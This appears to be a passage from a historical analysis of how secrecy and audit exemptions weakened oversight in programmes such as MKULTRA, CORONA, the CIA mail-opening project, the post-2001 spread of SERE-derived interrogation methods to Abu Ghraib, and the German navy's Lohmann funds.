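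The 1953 papers are attached to the CIA's *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA* (1963), a review by the agency's own Inspector General. They allowed the technical services division, which made the agency's gadgets and drugs, to spend 6% of its research budget without contracts or the regular audit. The stated reasons were that scientists feared for their reputations if their names appeared on a contract, and that as few people as possible inside the CIA should know. Each invoice still needed three certifications, but at least two came from the division's own officials. The CIA restored a limited audit within a year.

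Compartmentation also kept out the agency's doctors. In ARTICHOKE, an earlier interrogation project that used hypnosis and drugs, representatives of the offices involved had met almost monthly, and the medical staff were on call. According to the Church Committee's *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976), a Senate report on abuses by the intelligence agencies, MKULTRA excluded the medical staff from the main research and testing. The agency's security and medical offices held that nobody should receive LSD without a medical examination and a doctor who knew the drug, but the technical services division disagreed.

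Much of the research was conventional and took place in hospitals and universities. In the worst project, undercover narcotics officers working for the CIA slipped LSD to people who did not know they were in an experiment. The officers picked some of them at random in bars and took them to a CIA safehouse. The officers were not trained observers and could seldom follow a subject beyond the first few hours. Several people fell ill, and at least one went to hospital.

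Managers had an early warning. In November 1953 Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran MKULTRA, had a colleague put LSD into the after-dinner drinks of a group of Army scientists. One of them, Frank Olson, became severely disturbed and fell to his death from a New York hotel window just over a week later. Dulles wrote critical letters to Gottlieb and the superior who had approved the experiment. The two men were to read the letters and hand them back to the messenger, and were assured that the letters were not reprimands and would not go into any personnel file. On the day Dulles signed the letters, the Inspector General was reviewing a paper on another MKULTRA project, which planned to observe "unwitting persons" under questioning after they had been given a drug. The Church Committee found no evidence that the CIA ended that project before 1963.

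The Inspector General's office surveyed the division in 1957 and missed the covert tests, although the 1954 paper had passed through the office. One of its staff found them in 1963, during another survey. The inspectors learned that two people had full knowledge of MKULTRA, that most of this knowledge was unrecorded, and that the division kept no records of how it planned and approved covert tests. They wrote their report in a single copy and recommended an end to the testing of unwitting Americans, mainly because exposure would damage the agency. The tests stopped, and the CIA put much tighter controls on the rest of the programme.

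The Church Committee called it a paradox that the CIA's most controversial and sensitive projects had looser controls and weaker internal review than its ordinary work. This is expected under the model, because managers gain most from not knowing about the work that would be hardest to defend.

### What the managers knew

Several facts fit the theory well. Olson's death led to an inquiry into one experiment, and nobody widened it to MKULTRA. The CIA chose a man who matches the description of an unscrupulous patriot and later reported that the drugs were too unpredictable to use in operations. The Bureau of Narcotics, whose officers gave the drugs, showed a similar reluctance to know. Gottlieb wrote in 1967 that a new head of the bureau had approved the arrangement and said that he "didn't want to know the details", though the memo suggests that the new head understood it well enough. Gottlieb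 had an interest in spreading responsibility, so his account needs some caution.

The behaviour of John McCone, who succeeded Dulles as director, is more telling, because he let the covert tests continue until they needed his explicit approval. In May 1963 Helms told the Inspector General that he had briefed McCone on the tests, that McCone had not objected, and that they would therefore continue. The tests stopped after the written inspection report. Over the next year or so, Helms pressed for the CIA either to resume them or to cancel them for good, but got no decision. McCone's assistant testified that the director was not inclined to take the positive step of authorising them again.

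The evidence gives less support to the idea that managers truly did not know. Helms had proposed MKULTRA, and after the inspection he defended testing on unwitting people as the only realistic method. Dulles knew from the Olson case that his staff had secretly drugged people. More generally, *Internal Controls*, a chapter in the 1975 report of the Rockefeller Commission, a presidential inquiry into the CIA's activities inside the United States, concluded that top management had known of virtually all the activities the commission criticised, sometimes because junior staff had complained.

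These managers seem to have avoided records more than knowledge. McCone's assistant told the Church Committee that approval by not objecting was fairly common, and more likely for more sensitive projects, because it kept written records to a minimum. Joseph and Poznansky include this in an extension of the model, in which a manager who hears about the work informally bears more blame than one who doesn't know but less than one who signs. They find that this option makes controversial research more likely. If they are right, a rule that managers must be told about secret work may achieve little unless it also requires them to leave a record.

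The CIA's use of the drugs in operations abroad offers a rough comparison. Officers needed a senior official's approval, and from 1960 they needed it in writing each time. In a study that year, Gottlieb counted only nine operations with disabling drugs in eight years. The approval rule does not fully explain the low number, because the drugs worked badly and some officers objected to them on moral grounds. But Gottlieb also noted that officers had become defeatist about getting permission.

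### A satellite that an open agency refused

Joseph and Poznansky's second case turned out better. In the mid-1950s a US Air Force team wanted to build a satellite that could photograph the Soviet Union. The project was classified but not hidden within the government, and the Air Force reported its details to Congress. Donald Quarles, the Secretary of the Air Force, ruled that nobody could build even a mock-up without his approval, and he refused to start serious development. No one had yet put a satellite into orbit, the administration wanted to cut inessential defence spending, and President Eisenhower was promoting the peaceful use of space.

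A colonel on the team, Frederic Oder, then devised a plan his colleagues called Second Story. The Air Force would announce that it had cancelled the satellite, and the work would restart secretly under the CIA, whose director could spend money without showing what it was for. Eisenhower approved the plan, apparently in a note on the back of an envelope, and wanted only a handful of people to know. The project, CORONA, produced America's first reconnaissance satellite.

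CORONA comes close to an experiment, since an open organisation had turned down much the same idea. But the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, between the Air Force's refusal and the CIA's approval. Sputnik removed the main technical doubt and made the need look urgent, so Quarles might have changed his mind as well. Joseph and Poznansky recognise this and treat the months after Sputnik as a separate period. No one at the top chose ignorance either, because the president himself gave the order. CORONA is therefore only weak evidence that managers decline to look, though it is fair evidence that secrecy can protect a bold project from cautious officials.

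CORONA and MKULTRA were kept secret in the same way, with unvouchered money, spoken briefings and few papers. Their results probably differed partly because a satellite's failures are hard to hide from the people paying for it, who can see whether the photographs arrive. Nobody was in a position to notice failure in MKULTRA's covert drug tests. The National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that took over the spy satellites, later had poor bookkeeping despite its success in orbit.

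Joseph and Poznansky chose both cases themselves, and a third, the U-2 spy plane, appears in a supplement. They did not look for secret programmes whose managers asked hard questions, so the cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. Gottlieb never explained why he kept details from his superiors, and much of the MKULTRA evidence comes from popular histories. Joseph and Poznansky also write that Gottlieb destroyed the programme's files after Congress had asked to see them, but the Church Committee dates the destruction to January 1973, two years before the Senate set up its inquiry.

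### Did MKULTRA change the rest of the CIA?

The model has one researcher and one manager, and therefore nothing about the office next door. The record of MKULTRA has a little more.

The best evidence of spread comes from the technical services division itself. MKULTRA's share of the division's research budget rose from 6% to 20%. Its subjects grew to include sociology, anthropology and the study of handwriting, and the CIA's inspectors judged that many of these projects were not sensitive enough to justify a waiver. By 1963 the agency's support staff had developed other secure ways to pay for sensitive research, which the division could have used in some cases, and it did put part of the work through normal contracts. The head of the CIA's audit branch wrote that MKULTRA had often served as a device to escape normal controls for research that was not especially sensitive. This is spillover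 in the sense used here, because the availability of an exemption allowed work to avoid ordinary rules that should have covered it. It happened within one division and did not require anyone to copy others' habits.

Financial papers that surfaced later may not be further evidence, although they look like it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), the record of a hearing on those papers, lists 33 projects that MKULTRA paid for and that had nothing to do with drugs or behaviour. Dulles approved two fields of research in 1953, and the 33 projects may have belonged from the start to the second, which the CIA has blacked out in the published version.

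The CIA seems to have bypassed its reviewers and avoided written records even before Dulles signed the MKULTRA waiver, though the waiver may well have strengthened both habits. In 1950 a memo advised sending BLUEBIRD, the project that became ARTICHOKE, straight to the director instead of through the usual review committee. The division kept no written record of transfers of substances such as anthrax in its work with the Army on poisons and germs, which began in 1952. When President Nixon ordered the destruction of toxins in 1970, a CIA scientist kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison, which lay in a little-used laboratory for five years. He defended himself partly by pointing out that he had no written instruction to give it up.

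Secrecy also did harm outside the CIA without changing anyone's norms. The agency did not tell the Army's drug testers that secretly giving someone LSD had led to a death. The Army then began its own field tests, partly because it believed the drug had never caused lasting harm.

### The mail-opening programme

The CIA's mail-opening project overlapped with MKULTRA and outlasted it. From 1952 to 1973, officers intercepted letters passing through New York between the United States and the Soviet Union. They began by recording the outsides of envelopes but soon opened some of the letters, which violated federal law.

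The mail project and MKULTRA were both illegal at least in part, involved small groups inside a compartmented agency, and grew out of fear of the Soviet Union. According to *Internal Controls*, the Office of Security, which handled the mail, had a special right to bypass the normal chain of command and report directly to the director. But the mail project started before Dulles approved MKULTRA, so the drug programme cannot have caused it. A shared cause is more likely, and Joseph and Poznansky's model offers a possible one. If Congress sets x for a whole agency, managers in every secret unit have the same reason not to ask, so similar abuses can appear in several units that have no contact with each other.

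MKULTRA might still have helped the mail project to last, because the mild response to Olson's death could have taught managers elsewhere in the CIA that they had little to fear from their superiors. There is no direct evidence that it did. The CIA tightened its control of MKULTRA in 1963, but the stricter practice evidently did not spread to the mail project, which continued for another ten years. The Rockefeller Commission found that the Inspector General often knew of the activities the Commission examined and raised them with the leadership, but that only the covert drug tests ended as a result.

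### The missing files

In January 1973 Helms, the outgoing director, gave a spoken order to destroy the MKULTRA records. Gottlieb, who was also retiring, had suggested it and had his staff carry it out. Helms waived an agency rule that required officials to keep enough records for a stranger to reconstruct the complete story years later. He later said he wanted to spare outsiders who had helped the CIA from questions and embarrassment. At least one of Gottlieb's assistants protested, because the research had cost millions of dollars and would be hard to reconstruct.

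The exemption thus lasted longer than the programme. There is no evidence that other units took the order as permission to burn their own papers, and it came from the director, so it may reflect Helms more than the agency's habits. Because records had been destroyed, the Church Committee could not establish the full extent of the experiments, and the CIA could not trace the people it had drugged to offer them medical help.

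Seven boxes of MKULTRA records survived because a budget office had sent them to a records centre in 1970, against the usual practice. An employee found them in 1977 while answering a Freedom of Information Act request. They covered 149 projects, and Senator Edward Kennedy told the hearing that 86 universities and other institutions had taken part. Congress had previously known of just over 30. The papers are mostly vouchers and accounts, and they show little about the work the money paid for or who in the CIA had asked about it.

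## How did secret interrogation methods reach ordinary army units?

The surviving MKULTRA papers show an exemption spreading inside one division of the CIA. Harsh interrogation methods spread much further between 2001 and 2004. They began as exercises in a course for American troops, and within two years soldiers were using some of them on prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison outside Baghdad. The methods got there through Guantánamo Bay, the US naval base in Cuba where the military held suspected terrorists, and through secretive special operations units in Afghanistan and Iraq. In April 2004 the press published photographs of the abuse at Abu Ghraib.

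The most detailed account of how these methods spread is the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008). The committee's staff reviewed more than 200,000 pages of documents, most of them from the Pentagon, interviewed over 70 people and sent written questions to more than 200. Censors blacked out many passages about the special operations units and other agencies, but the committee could still identify the person, paper or visit that spread the methods at almost every step.

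### A course in resisting torture

The Survival, Evasion, Resistance and Escape (SERE) course prepares troops for capture by an enemy that ignores the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect prisoners of war. Instructors playing hostile interrogators strip, hood and slap students, disrupt their sleep and make them hold painful postures known as stress positions. Until November 2007 the Navy's school also used waterboarding, in which instructors pour water over the face of a student strapped to a board. Some of the exercises imitate methods that Chinese Communist interrogators used in the Korean War to get false confessions from American prisoners.

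The schools protect students during these exercises. Medical staff screen the students, psychologists stay on hand, written rules limit how long and how hard instructors may press, and a student can stop the exercise with a set phrase. Instructors train for nearly a year, and colleagues watch them for "behavioral drift", which can lead them to abuse students. *Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (Levin, 2009), a Senate speech by the committee's chairman, quotes an email that the Army's senior SERE psychologist sent to Guantánamo staff in October 2002. The psychologist warned that physical pressure was very unlikely to produce more accurate information and very likely to make prisoners resist harder.

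The Pentagon's Joint Personnel Recovery Agency oversees the course. In December 2001 the office of the Pentagon's General Counsel, William Haynes, asked the agency for information on the "exploitation" of detainees. The committee knew of no earlier request of this kind. In July 2002 the office asked again, and the agency sent a list of SERE techniques and a psychologist's memo on how they affected students. The deputy counsel who made the request confirmed that one purpose was to "reverse engineer" the techniques.

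### The CIA's programme

In February 2002 President Bush decided that the Geneva Conventions did not protect al-Qaeda or Taliban prisoners, but that the armed forces would still treat them humanely as a matter of policy. CIA lawyers wanted to limit how far any such policy applied to their agency, according to a State Department memo from the same month. The President addressed his statement to the military, and the committee knew of no equivalent for other agencies. So when the CIA began holding and questioning senior al-Qaeda suspects that spring, it was not bound by the rule that applied to soldiers.

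On 1 August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the rest of the government, issued two opinions on interrogation. One defined torture so narrowly that physical pain had to be as intense as that of organ failure or death to qualify. In the other, the office advised the CIA that specific techniques, including waterboarding, were lawful. Jay Bybee, who signed both, said that he had drawn on an assessment of the psychological effects of SERE training. The office thus relied partly on evidence about volunteers, who could stop at any moment, to decide what the CIA could do to prisoners.

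The recovery agency's staff also trained interrogators from a government agency that the published report does not name. At the second of two sessions, in November 2002, they described how to waterboard someone, although none of them was qualified to teach it. The lead instructor did not know that the Navy's school allowed a cloth over a student's face for at most 20 seconds, so the interrogators learned of the technique without the limit that made it tolerable in training.

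### Guantánamo

Staff at the military's prison at Guantánamo learned the same ideas from SERE instructors and from a CIA lawyer. In September 2002 a group of the prison's interrogators and behavioural scientists travelled to Fort Bragg, an Army base in North Carolina, for training by SERE instructors. At a staff meeting at Guantánamo on 2 October, the chief lawyer of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center gave legal advice close to the Justice Department's narrow reading of torture. According to the minutes, he said, "If the detainee dies you're doing it wrong."

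Two of the scientists who had been to Fort Bragg drafted a memo proposing new techniques. One said a memo without coercive methods "wasn't going to go very far". On 11 October the prison's commander used their ideas in a formal request to his superiors.

Lawyers for the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps all raised legal concerns about the request and asked for a fuller review. Captain Jane Dalton, legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, started one. She testified that the Chairman then told her Haynes wanted the review stopped, partly because people were going to see the request and the services' criticism of it. Neither man recalled this, but they did not dispute her account. On 2 December Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved 15 of the 18 techniques for use at Guantánamo, including stress positions, removal of clothing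 and the use of a prisoner's fear of dogs. He apparently gave no written guidance on how to apply them.

Staff at Guantánamo then drafted a procedure, assuming that tactics that "break" SERE students would also break real detainees. At the end of December, two Navy instructors showed about 24 interrogation staff how to slap people and put them in stress positions. Three days later, Major General Geoffrey Miller, by then the prison's commander, told the instructors that he did not want his interrogators using these methods, but not everyone at the training heard about it.

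### Afghanistan

A special mission unit in Afghanistan, part of the secretive special operations forces, sent a team to Guantánamo from 8 to 10 October 2002, while staff there were finishing their request to use certain interrogation methods. Later that month the unit's commander received a proposal for strip searches, hoods, dogs and exposure to heat and cold, all of which resembled methods in Guantánamo's request.

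In January 2003 the commander approved the unit's first written interrogation policy. It added isolation, stress positions, sleep deprivation and the use of several interrogators at once to the approaches in the Army's field manual. The interrogator who drafted it had read Guantánamo's list, but he told investigators that the methods used there had not influenced him. The Pentagon's Inspector General later concluded that Rumsfeld's order had influenced the policy. A review by the unit's lawyer supports that conclusion. The lawyer called Rumsfeld's approval "the most persuasive argument" for using advanced techniques, and reasoned that if they were lawful at Guantánamo, they were also lawful in Afghanistan.

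Rumsfeld withdrew his approval on 15 January, in a memo to the command responsible for Guantánamo. That month Captain Carolyn Wood, who ran the intelligence section for ordinary forces at Bagram air base in Afghanistan, asked Guantánamo about its rules. Guantánamo's operations officer faxed the December order to her command, according to the head of interrogators there, who did not know whether anyone had also sent the cancellation.

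The command in Afghanistan did learn of the cancellation, but the news made little difference. On 24 January one of its lawyers wrote a memo that mentioned the cancellation, listed the harsh methods that interrogators had been using and recommended more, including removing prisoners' clothes and frightening them with muzzled dogs. Copies went to the Pentagon, and when nobody told the command to stop, it treated the methods as available. Within three weeks the special mission unit had added dogs to its policy.

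Copying may not explain all of the abuse at Bagram. Two prisoners, Habibullah and Dilawar, died there in December 2002. Army investigators found that stress positions and sleep deprivation, together with other mistreatment, caused or directly contributed to their deaths. No written policy at Bagram appears to have included either method at the time. Interrogators may have heard about the methods from colleagues elsewhere, or they may have started using them on their own.

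### Iraq

Shortly before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the special mission unit preparing to go there obtained the Afghan unit's policy, changed the letterhead and adopted the rest word for word. The Bush administration accepted that the Geneva Conventions applied in Iraq, so the legal reasoning behind the policy did not apply there. The policy was partly modelled on the CIA's methods, but that spring the CIA's General Counsel telephoned Haynes to say that the unit's interrogators were using more aggressive techniques than the CIA used on the same prisoners.

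The unit's lawyers drafted a new policy in July 2003 and tried to get the commander to sign it. One lawyer said he had repeatedly told the commander's aide about it and supplied new copies, but that the commander kept "losing" them. The commander told the committee that he did not think he had ever seen an interrogation policy, though he knew his staff used dogs, stress positions and sleep deprivation. The CIA's managers had avoided written approval of drug tests in much the same way. The unit's lawyers told its interrogators to follow the unsigned policy, so the missing signature had little effect on them.

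By mid-June 2003, prisoners were telling staff of the Iraq Survey Group, which was looking for weapons of mass destruction, that the unit had beaten them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Reviews Detainee Abuse Investigations*, the Pentagon's Inspector General found that only the publicity over Abu Ghraib, nearly a year later, brought the matter to generals and admirals. But the Survey Group's commander was a general and had heard some of the complaints, so the failure was probably in getting anyone with power over the unit to act.

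Secrecy seems to have hidden the unit's rules from senior officers better than from junior ones. Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, who commanded the ordinary forces in Iraq, and Colonel Thomas Pappas, who commanded the military intelligence brigade at Abu Ghraib, both told the committee they did not know which techniques the unit allowed, even though Pappas's brigade had lent it interrogators. Sanchez thought these interrogators remained under his rules, while Pappas thought they had to follow the unit's. The unit's policy reached one of Pappas's battalion commanders, who gave it to a warrant officer, who gave it to Captain Wood.

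Wood had moved from Bagram to Abu Ghraib, where she took charge of interrogation in August 2003. The prison had no written interrogation rules, and she wanted some because the lack of them had caused trouble in Afghanistan. She and her staff corrected the grammar of the special mission unit's policy, changed the heading and signature block, and submitted it to their superiors as a proposed policy for Abu Ghraib. She later described this as a "natural progression", because she understood the unit already had approval for the techniques.

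Wood's superiors were asking for more such techniques. In mid-August a captain at Sanchez's headquarters emailed intelligence units to ask for a "wish list" of techniques and wrote that "the gloves are coming off". A warrant officer, who was later convicted of negligent homicide over the death of an Iraqi prisoner, suggested techniques modelled on SERE, such as slaps and close confinement, and added the use of dogs and snakes. When Wood resubmitted her proposal, two lawyers from headquarters told her that they saw nothing wrong with it.

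At the end of August Miller arrived from Guantánamo to advise on interrogation. He said he had told Sanchez that the Geneva Conventions applied in Iraq, but Pappas recalled being told that "we had to get tougher", and a warrant officer said Miller had accused the Iraq Survey Group of "running a country club". Miller's lawyer left behind the list of 24 milder techniques Rumsfeld had approved for Guantánamo in April 2003. Three interrogators and three analysts from Guantánamo later joined the staff at Abu Ghraib.

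On 14 September Sanchez issued the first interrogation policy for ordinary forces in Iraq. It contained all 24 techniques on the Guantánamo list and several from the special mission unit's policy, including dogs, stress positions, loud music and sleep control. He knew lawyers were still arguing over some of them. Within days Major Carrie Ricci, a lawyer at US Central Command, the headquarters above Sanchez, wrote that many of the techniques appeared to violate the Conventions. Sanchez withdrew them on 12 October.

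After the withdrawal, it was still unclear what interrogators could do. Wood had based her staff's rules partly on an early draft of the September policy, so they listed sensory deprivation as approved, although Sanchez had never approved it. The safety section of the October version still mentioned muzzled dogs, and Pappas believed that this let him authorise their use in interrogations. Sanchez said that he alone could do so. The special mission unit issued its own policy on 25 October, which still included dogs and stress positions. Central Command's lawyers had corrected the ordinary forces within a month, but the committee concluded that the command had failed to oversee the special mission unit properly.

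### The Army's explanation

An Army inquiry under Major General George Fay and Lieutenant General Anthony Jones reported in August 2004, four years before the Senate committee did. It found that no policy had caused the violent and sexual abuse at Abu Ghraib, and it blamed a small group of soldiers and civilians and a failure of leadership. According to the Department of Defense's *Special Defense Department Briefing on Results of Investigation of Military Intelligence Activities* (2004), Fay and Jones had reported on Pappas's military intelligence brigade, while an earlier inquiry had covered the military police. The generals were therefore better placed to find failures of command in the brigade than to judge how policy had developed in Washington and Cuba.

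The Army's findings still support much of the Senate committee's account. Fay and Jones found that guidance from other theatres had confused the interrogators. Fay traced the stripping of prisoners through Afghanistan to Guantánamo, and said that Rumsfeld's December 2002 order had contributed to the use of aggressive techniques at Abu Ghraib.

Fay and Jones also found that soldiers believed other agencies, chiefly the CIA, had different rules. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Spurned Prison Rules, Report Says* reported their findings that CIA officers had brought weapons into interrogations and kept at least eight prisoners off the register. Three of these were Saudi medical workers on the American side. The CIA had asked the prison to hold them under false names, so when Secretary of State Colin Powell asked for a search, the military told him it did not have them. Another unregistered prisoner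 died in a shower room, probably from a head injury during his capture. Army rules would have required a medical check when he arrived.

The generals wrote that CIA practices had led to "a loss of accountability" and an "unhealthy mystique" at the prison. They said the lieutenant colonel in charge of the interrogation centre had become fascinated by the CIA officers, who persuaded him and his superiors to let them work outside local rules. This is close to the prestige that Simmel thought secrets give to those who hold them. The arrangement also made the Army's own record of its prisoners false.

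US intelligence officials disputed the Army report's broad allegations about the CIA, and one told the Los Angeles Times that neither the report's text nor its annexes supported them. The CIA's spokesman declined to comment, and its Inspector General had opened an investigation in May. Fay said the CIA had made it clear to him that it would investigate itself. His findings about CIA officers therefore rest mostly on what soldiers saw and said, which is good evidence of how the CIA looked to soldiers but weaker evidence of what its officers had permission to do. The Army's report did not implicate the CIA in the sexual humiliation of prisoners.

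### Which abuses the chain explains

The committee argued that stripping, stress positions and the use of dogs appeared in Iraq only after officials had approved them for Guantánamo and Afghanistan. The dates fit, but the copied documents are stronger evidence, because officers who invented similar methods independently would not have produced the same text. Pressure for intelligence also mattered. Casualties were rising in Iraq, and Wood spoke of growing demands from above. Officers in several places wanted harsher methods partly because of this pressure, and they chose the same ones because they copied existing policies.

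The evidence that secret methods reached ordinary units is strongest for dogs and nudity. Dogs arrived at Abu Ghraib on 20 November 2003, and Fay dated the first abuse with them to four days later. Pappas approved their use on three prisoners in December. The command's policy for Iraq never included stripping, yet the commander of a military police battalion saw 12 to 15 naked prisoners in their cells, and the head of the interrogation centre told the commander that this was normal practice. Interrogators who had served at Guantánamo were among those who stripped prisoners. The evidence is weaker for sleep deprivation and stress positions, which Bagram's interrogators were using before any written policy there allowed them.

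Nothing in the chain authorised or recommended sexual assault or beatings. The Army's explanation, that individuals committed crimes under poor leadership, is more convincing for these acts. But Fay also wrote that what began as nakedness, humiliation and forced exercise had carried over into sexual and physical assaults. If he is right, the policies made the worst abuse easier to commit, because guards had already grown used to seeing naked and frightened prisoners. This would be hard to prove for any particular assault. Levin went further in his speech, saying that claims blaming the abuse on a "few bad apples" were simply false and that senior officials bore significant responsibility for the conditions that led to it.

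### Policy or spillover?

Much of this spread had a senior official's signature on it, which suggests policy more than spillover. The balance differs from step to step.

| Where the methods went | What carried them | Who had approved them for that place |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed agency, July and November 2002 | SERE instructors | Pentagon officials approved the training |
| Guantánamo, September 2002 to January 2003 | Training visits and a CIA lawyer's advice | Rumsfeld, for six weeks |
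| Afghanistan, October 2002 to February 2003 | A visiting team and a faxed order | Only commanders and lawyers in Afghanistan |
| The special mission unit in Iraq, February 2003 | A policy with a new letterhead | The unit itself |
| Abu Ghraib, July and August 2003 | Captain Wood's copy of the unit's policy | Nobody until 14 September |
| All ordinary forces in Iraq, September 2003 | Wood's proposal, Miller's visit and the April 2003 list | Sanchez, for four weeks |

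Guantánamo's use of the techniques between 2 December and 15 January was policy, though not open policy if Dalton is right that Haynes wanted to keep the criticism hidden. Even there, interrogators had begun a harsh interrogation of one prisoner, Mohammed al-Khatani, more than a week before Rumsfeld signed.

Afghanistan is the clearest case of the techniques spreading beyond the place they were approved for. Rumsfeld had approved them for one prison, and in the spring of 2003 Haynes was still willing to support them only for the command that ran it. Officers in Afghanistan used them anyway. This suggests that careful drafting may not keep an exemption within its limits. Although the order named the place it applied to, a lawyer elsewhere treated it as a precedent, reasoning that techniques legal at that prison must be legal in other places too. Secret exemptions may be especially likely to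 spread this way, because a lawyer who hears of one may know of the approval but not of the objections to it.

Sanchez had the authority to issue his September 2003 policy, and lawyers above him disputed it. But part of its content came from a secret unit whose rules he said he did not know. A signature on such a policy makes the practice official, but it does not show that the signer freely chose it from among the alternatives.

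### The people who refused

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) first withdrew from an interrogation in the spring of 2002. Two of its agents had begun questioning Abu Zubaydah, the first major al-Qaeda suspect in CIA custody, before CIA officers took over with harsher methods. One agent called these methods "borderline torture" and left. The other, who had been through SERE training, had no moral objection and stayed until early June. The FBI's director then decided that agents would take no part in methods the bureau did not normally use in the United States, whatever the Justice Department's lawyers said about their legality.

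At Guantánamo the FBI worked alongside the Criminal Investigation Task Force, a team of detectives from the Army, Navy and Air Force. In November 2002 both objected to the plan for Khatani's interrogation. They proposed building rapport over a long period instead, and warned that coercion could be illegal and produce unreliable information. Miller went ahead with the plan on 23 November. Two days later a task force lawyer wrote that, under its policy, its staff would "stand clear" and offer no help or advice. A senior FBI lawyer used nearly the same phrase the following week. In December the task force put the rule in writing for all its agents.

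The task force's commander said Miller had told him that the task force would not get the information from the interrogations if it refused to take part in them. Miller later told its deputy commander that "you have got to put on the same jersey" to be on the team.

The objectors could hold out partly because they did not work for Miller. The FBI answered to its own director, and the task force could take complaints up two routes because its commander was an Army colonel and his deputy was a civilian from the Naval Criminal Investigative Service. They also had their own rules, which a local commander could not change, and their work had to stand up in court. The Navy service's chief psychologist wrote that if the plan went ahead, cross-examination in a military trial could force him to testify against it. The military dismissed the charges against Khatani in May 2008 without giving a reason.

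Alberto Mora, the Navy's General Counsel, learned of the interrogations on 17 December 2002 through the Naval Criminal Investigative Service. He read Rumsfeld's order and the legal analysis behind it, which he thought incompetent. With the permission of the Secretary of the Navy, he told Haynes that some of the techniques could amount to torture. When he found in January that nothing had changed, he went back. On 15 January he delivered a draft memo calling most of the harsher techniques cruel and unusual at the least, and said he would sign it that afternoon unless he heard that Rumsfeld was suspending the techniques. Rumsfeld cancelled his approval the same day.

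Mora threatened to create a record, which managers of secret work most want to avoid. His threat may not have been the only cause. The general in charge of the command above Guantánamo said Rumsfeld had called him some days earlier about stopping the interrogation. Dalton had raised her own concerns through the Joint Staff, and her review ended when the Chairman relayed a request to stop it. Mora reported to the Navy's civilian head, so neither Haynes nor the Chairman could simply tell him to drop the matter.

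These refusals did more to keep the objectors' own organisations out of the abuse than to stop it. Khatani's interrogation ran for over seven weeks after the task force objected, and by the time Mora succeeded, the special mission unit in Afghanistan already had its interrogation policy. Rumsfeld set up a working group to review interrogation methods, and Haynes had it rely on a new Justice Department opinion over the protests of Mora and other military lawyers. Still, the list Rumsfeld approved in April was much milder than December's. The FBI's record was mixed. A task force official said the bureau had suggested sending Khatani to a third country, which the task force opposed as possibly unlawful, and the FBI's director said he did not hear of his agents' concerns about Guantánamo until May 2004.

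Objectors inside the ordinary chain of command in Iraq had less to rely on. Major Nathan Hoepner, an intelligence officer, answered the August 2003 "wish list" email by telling his colleagues that rising casualties did not justify abandoning their standards. A month later Sanchez approved the use of dogs and stress positions. Ricci, who worked at a headquarters above Sanchez's, got them withdrawn by relying on a treaty that everyone agreed was in force. In Afghanistan, the President had ruled that the same treaty did not protect these prisoners, and a lawyer in her own headquarters thought that the Guantánamo techniques were legal.

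## What did secret military programmes do to audit and reporting?

An exemption from audit does damage by leaving senior people unable to tell what their own organisation is buying. Four secret military programmes that escaped normal audit ended in public scandal: a German navy fund of the 1920s, a US Army unit called Yellow Fruit, the American agency that runs spy satellites, and the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb. In some of them leaders had knowingly agreed to break a rule, and in others they had lost track of what their staff were doing.

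### The German navy's black funds

The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having submarines or military aircraft after the First World War. The German navy worked on both in secret and paid for them from "black" funds outside the public budget. *The Lohmann Affair*, a CIA article that draws on captured German documents, puts these funds at about $30 million, most of it from the sale of warships that the Allies had ordered Germany to scrap. In early 1923 the navy put Captain Walter Lohmann, head of its transport division, in charge of spending the money.

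Lohmann was exempt from almost every check. He chose the only inspector who audited the funds, and that inspector could look for bad bookkeeping but not ask whether a project was sensible. The defence minister, Otto Gessler, and the navy's commander trusted Lohmann and left the decisions to him. Gessler wrote in his memoirs that Lohmann was to put secrecy first and take all the blame if anything went wrong. This resembles the cost passing in Joseph and Poznansky's model of the CIA, except that here the manager seems to have arranged it in advance.

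Much of the secret work was good. Lohmann subsidised a design bureau in the Netherlands, and a Spanish shipyard agreed to build its submarine. By 1927 Germany had several successful prototype aircraft. But the funds were running out, and from about 1926 he tried to refill them through business. He backed a scheme to raise sunken ships by surrounding them with ice, another to make motor fuel from potatoes, and a company meant to take the British bacon market from the Danes, but all of them failed.

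Lohmann spent much more on films. Between 1924 and 1927 he put over $2.5 million into Phoebus, a film company with capital of about $1 million, because he wanted patriotic films and foreign offices that could hide spies. He told his superiors about only one of the five grants, a bank loan that needed a government guarantee. To get their signatures, he said that a manufacturer of raw film would bear any loss, although he had promised the manufacturer in writing that it would not have to pay. In 1927 he signed guarantees for two more loans himself, in the name of the German state.

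The exemption left the navy's leaders unaware of some of what their own service was doing. Several divisions of the naval staff helped with Lohmann's projects, so many officers knew about parts of the work, but he started some projects without telling even the commander-in-chief. Schuessler (1937) compiled the navy's own secret history of these years, *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919*. Prosecutors later read its table of contents into the record of the Nuremberg trial. In the text on the history website PHDN (1945), the heading for the years up to the scandal describes the navy as arming "behind the back" of both the government and parliament.

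The affair came out through the film company's debts. Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist on the *Berliner Tageblatt*, suspected that Phoebus had official support, and a former director who had resigned in disgust told him about the loans. Wenkel checked the story and published it in August 1927. He thought the navy was trying to help the political right and missed the secret rearmament. He had also learned of the bank that Lohmann used to pay for his projects, which could have led to most of the rest, but nobody followed that lead.

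The government hushed the matter up by pressing the newspaper into silence and asking party leaders to keep quiet. Gessler resigned in January 1928, and the navy's commander lost his post that autumn. Lohmann retired on a reduced pension, partly because a court-martial might have revealed the treaty breaches.

In private, the cabinet introduced real controls. It created a commission that had to approve every secret project, consisting of the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the national accounting office. The navy gave the money it diverted from its public budget to an ordinary budget officer who could not start or run projects, so the person keeping the accounts no longer chose what to buy. According to the CIA article, nobody abused the powers of secrecy again, although illegal spending rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933. The article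 bases that conclusion on official records, so it would miss any abuse that nobody wrote down.

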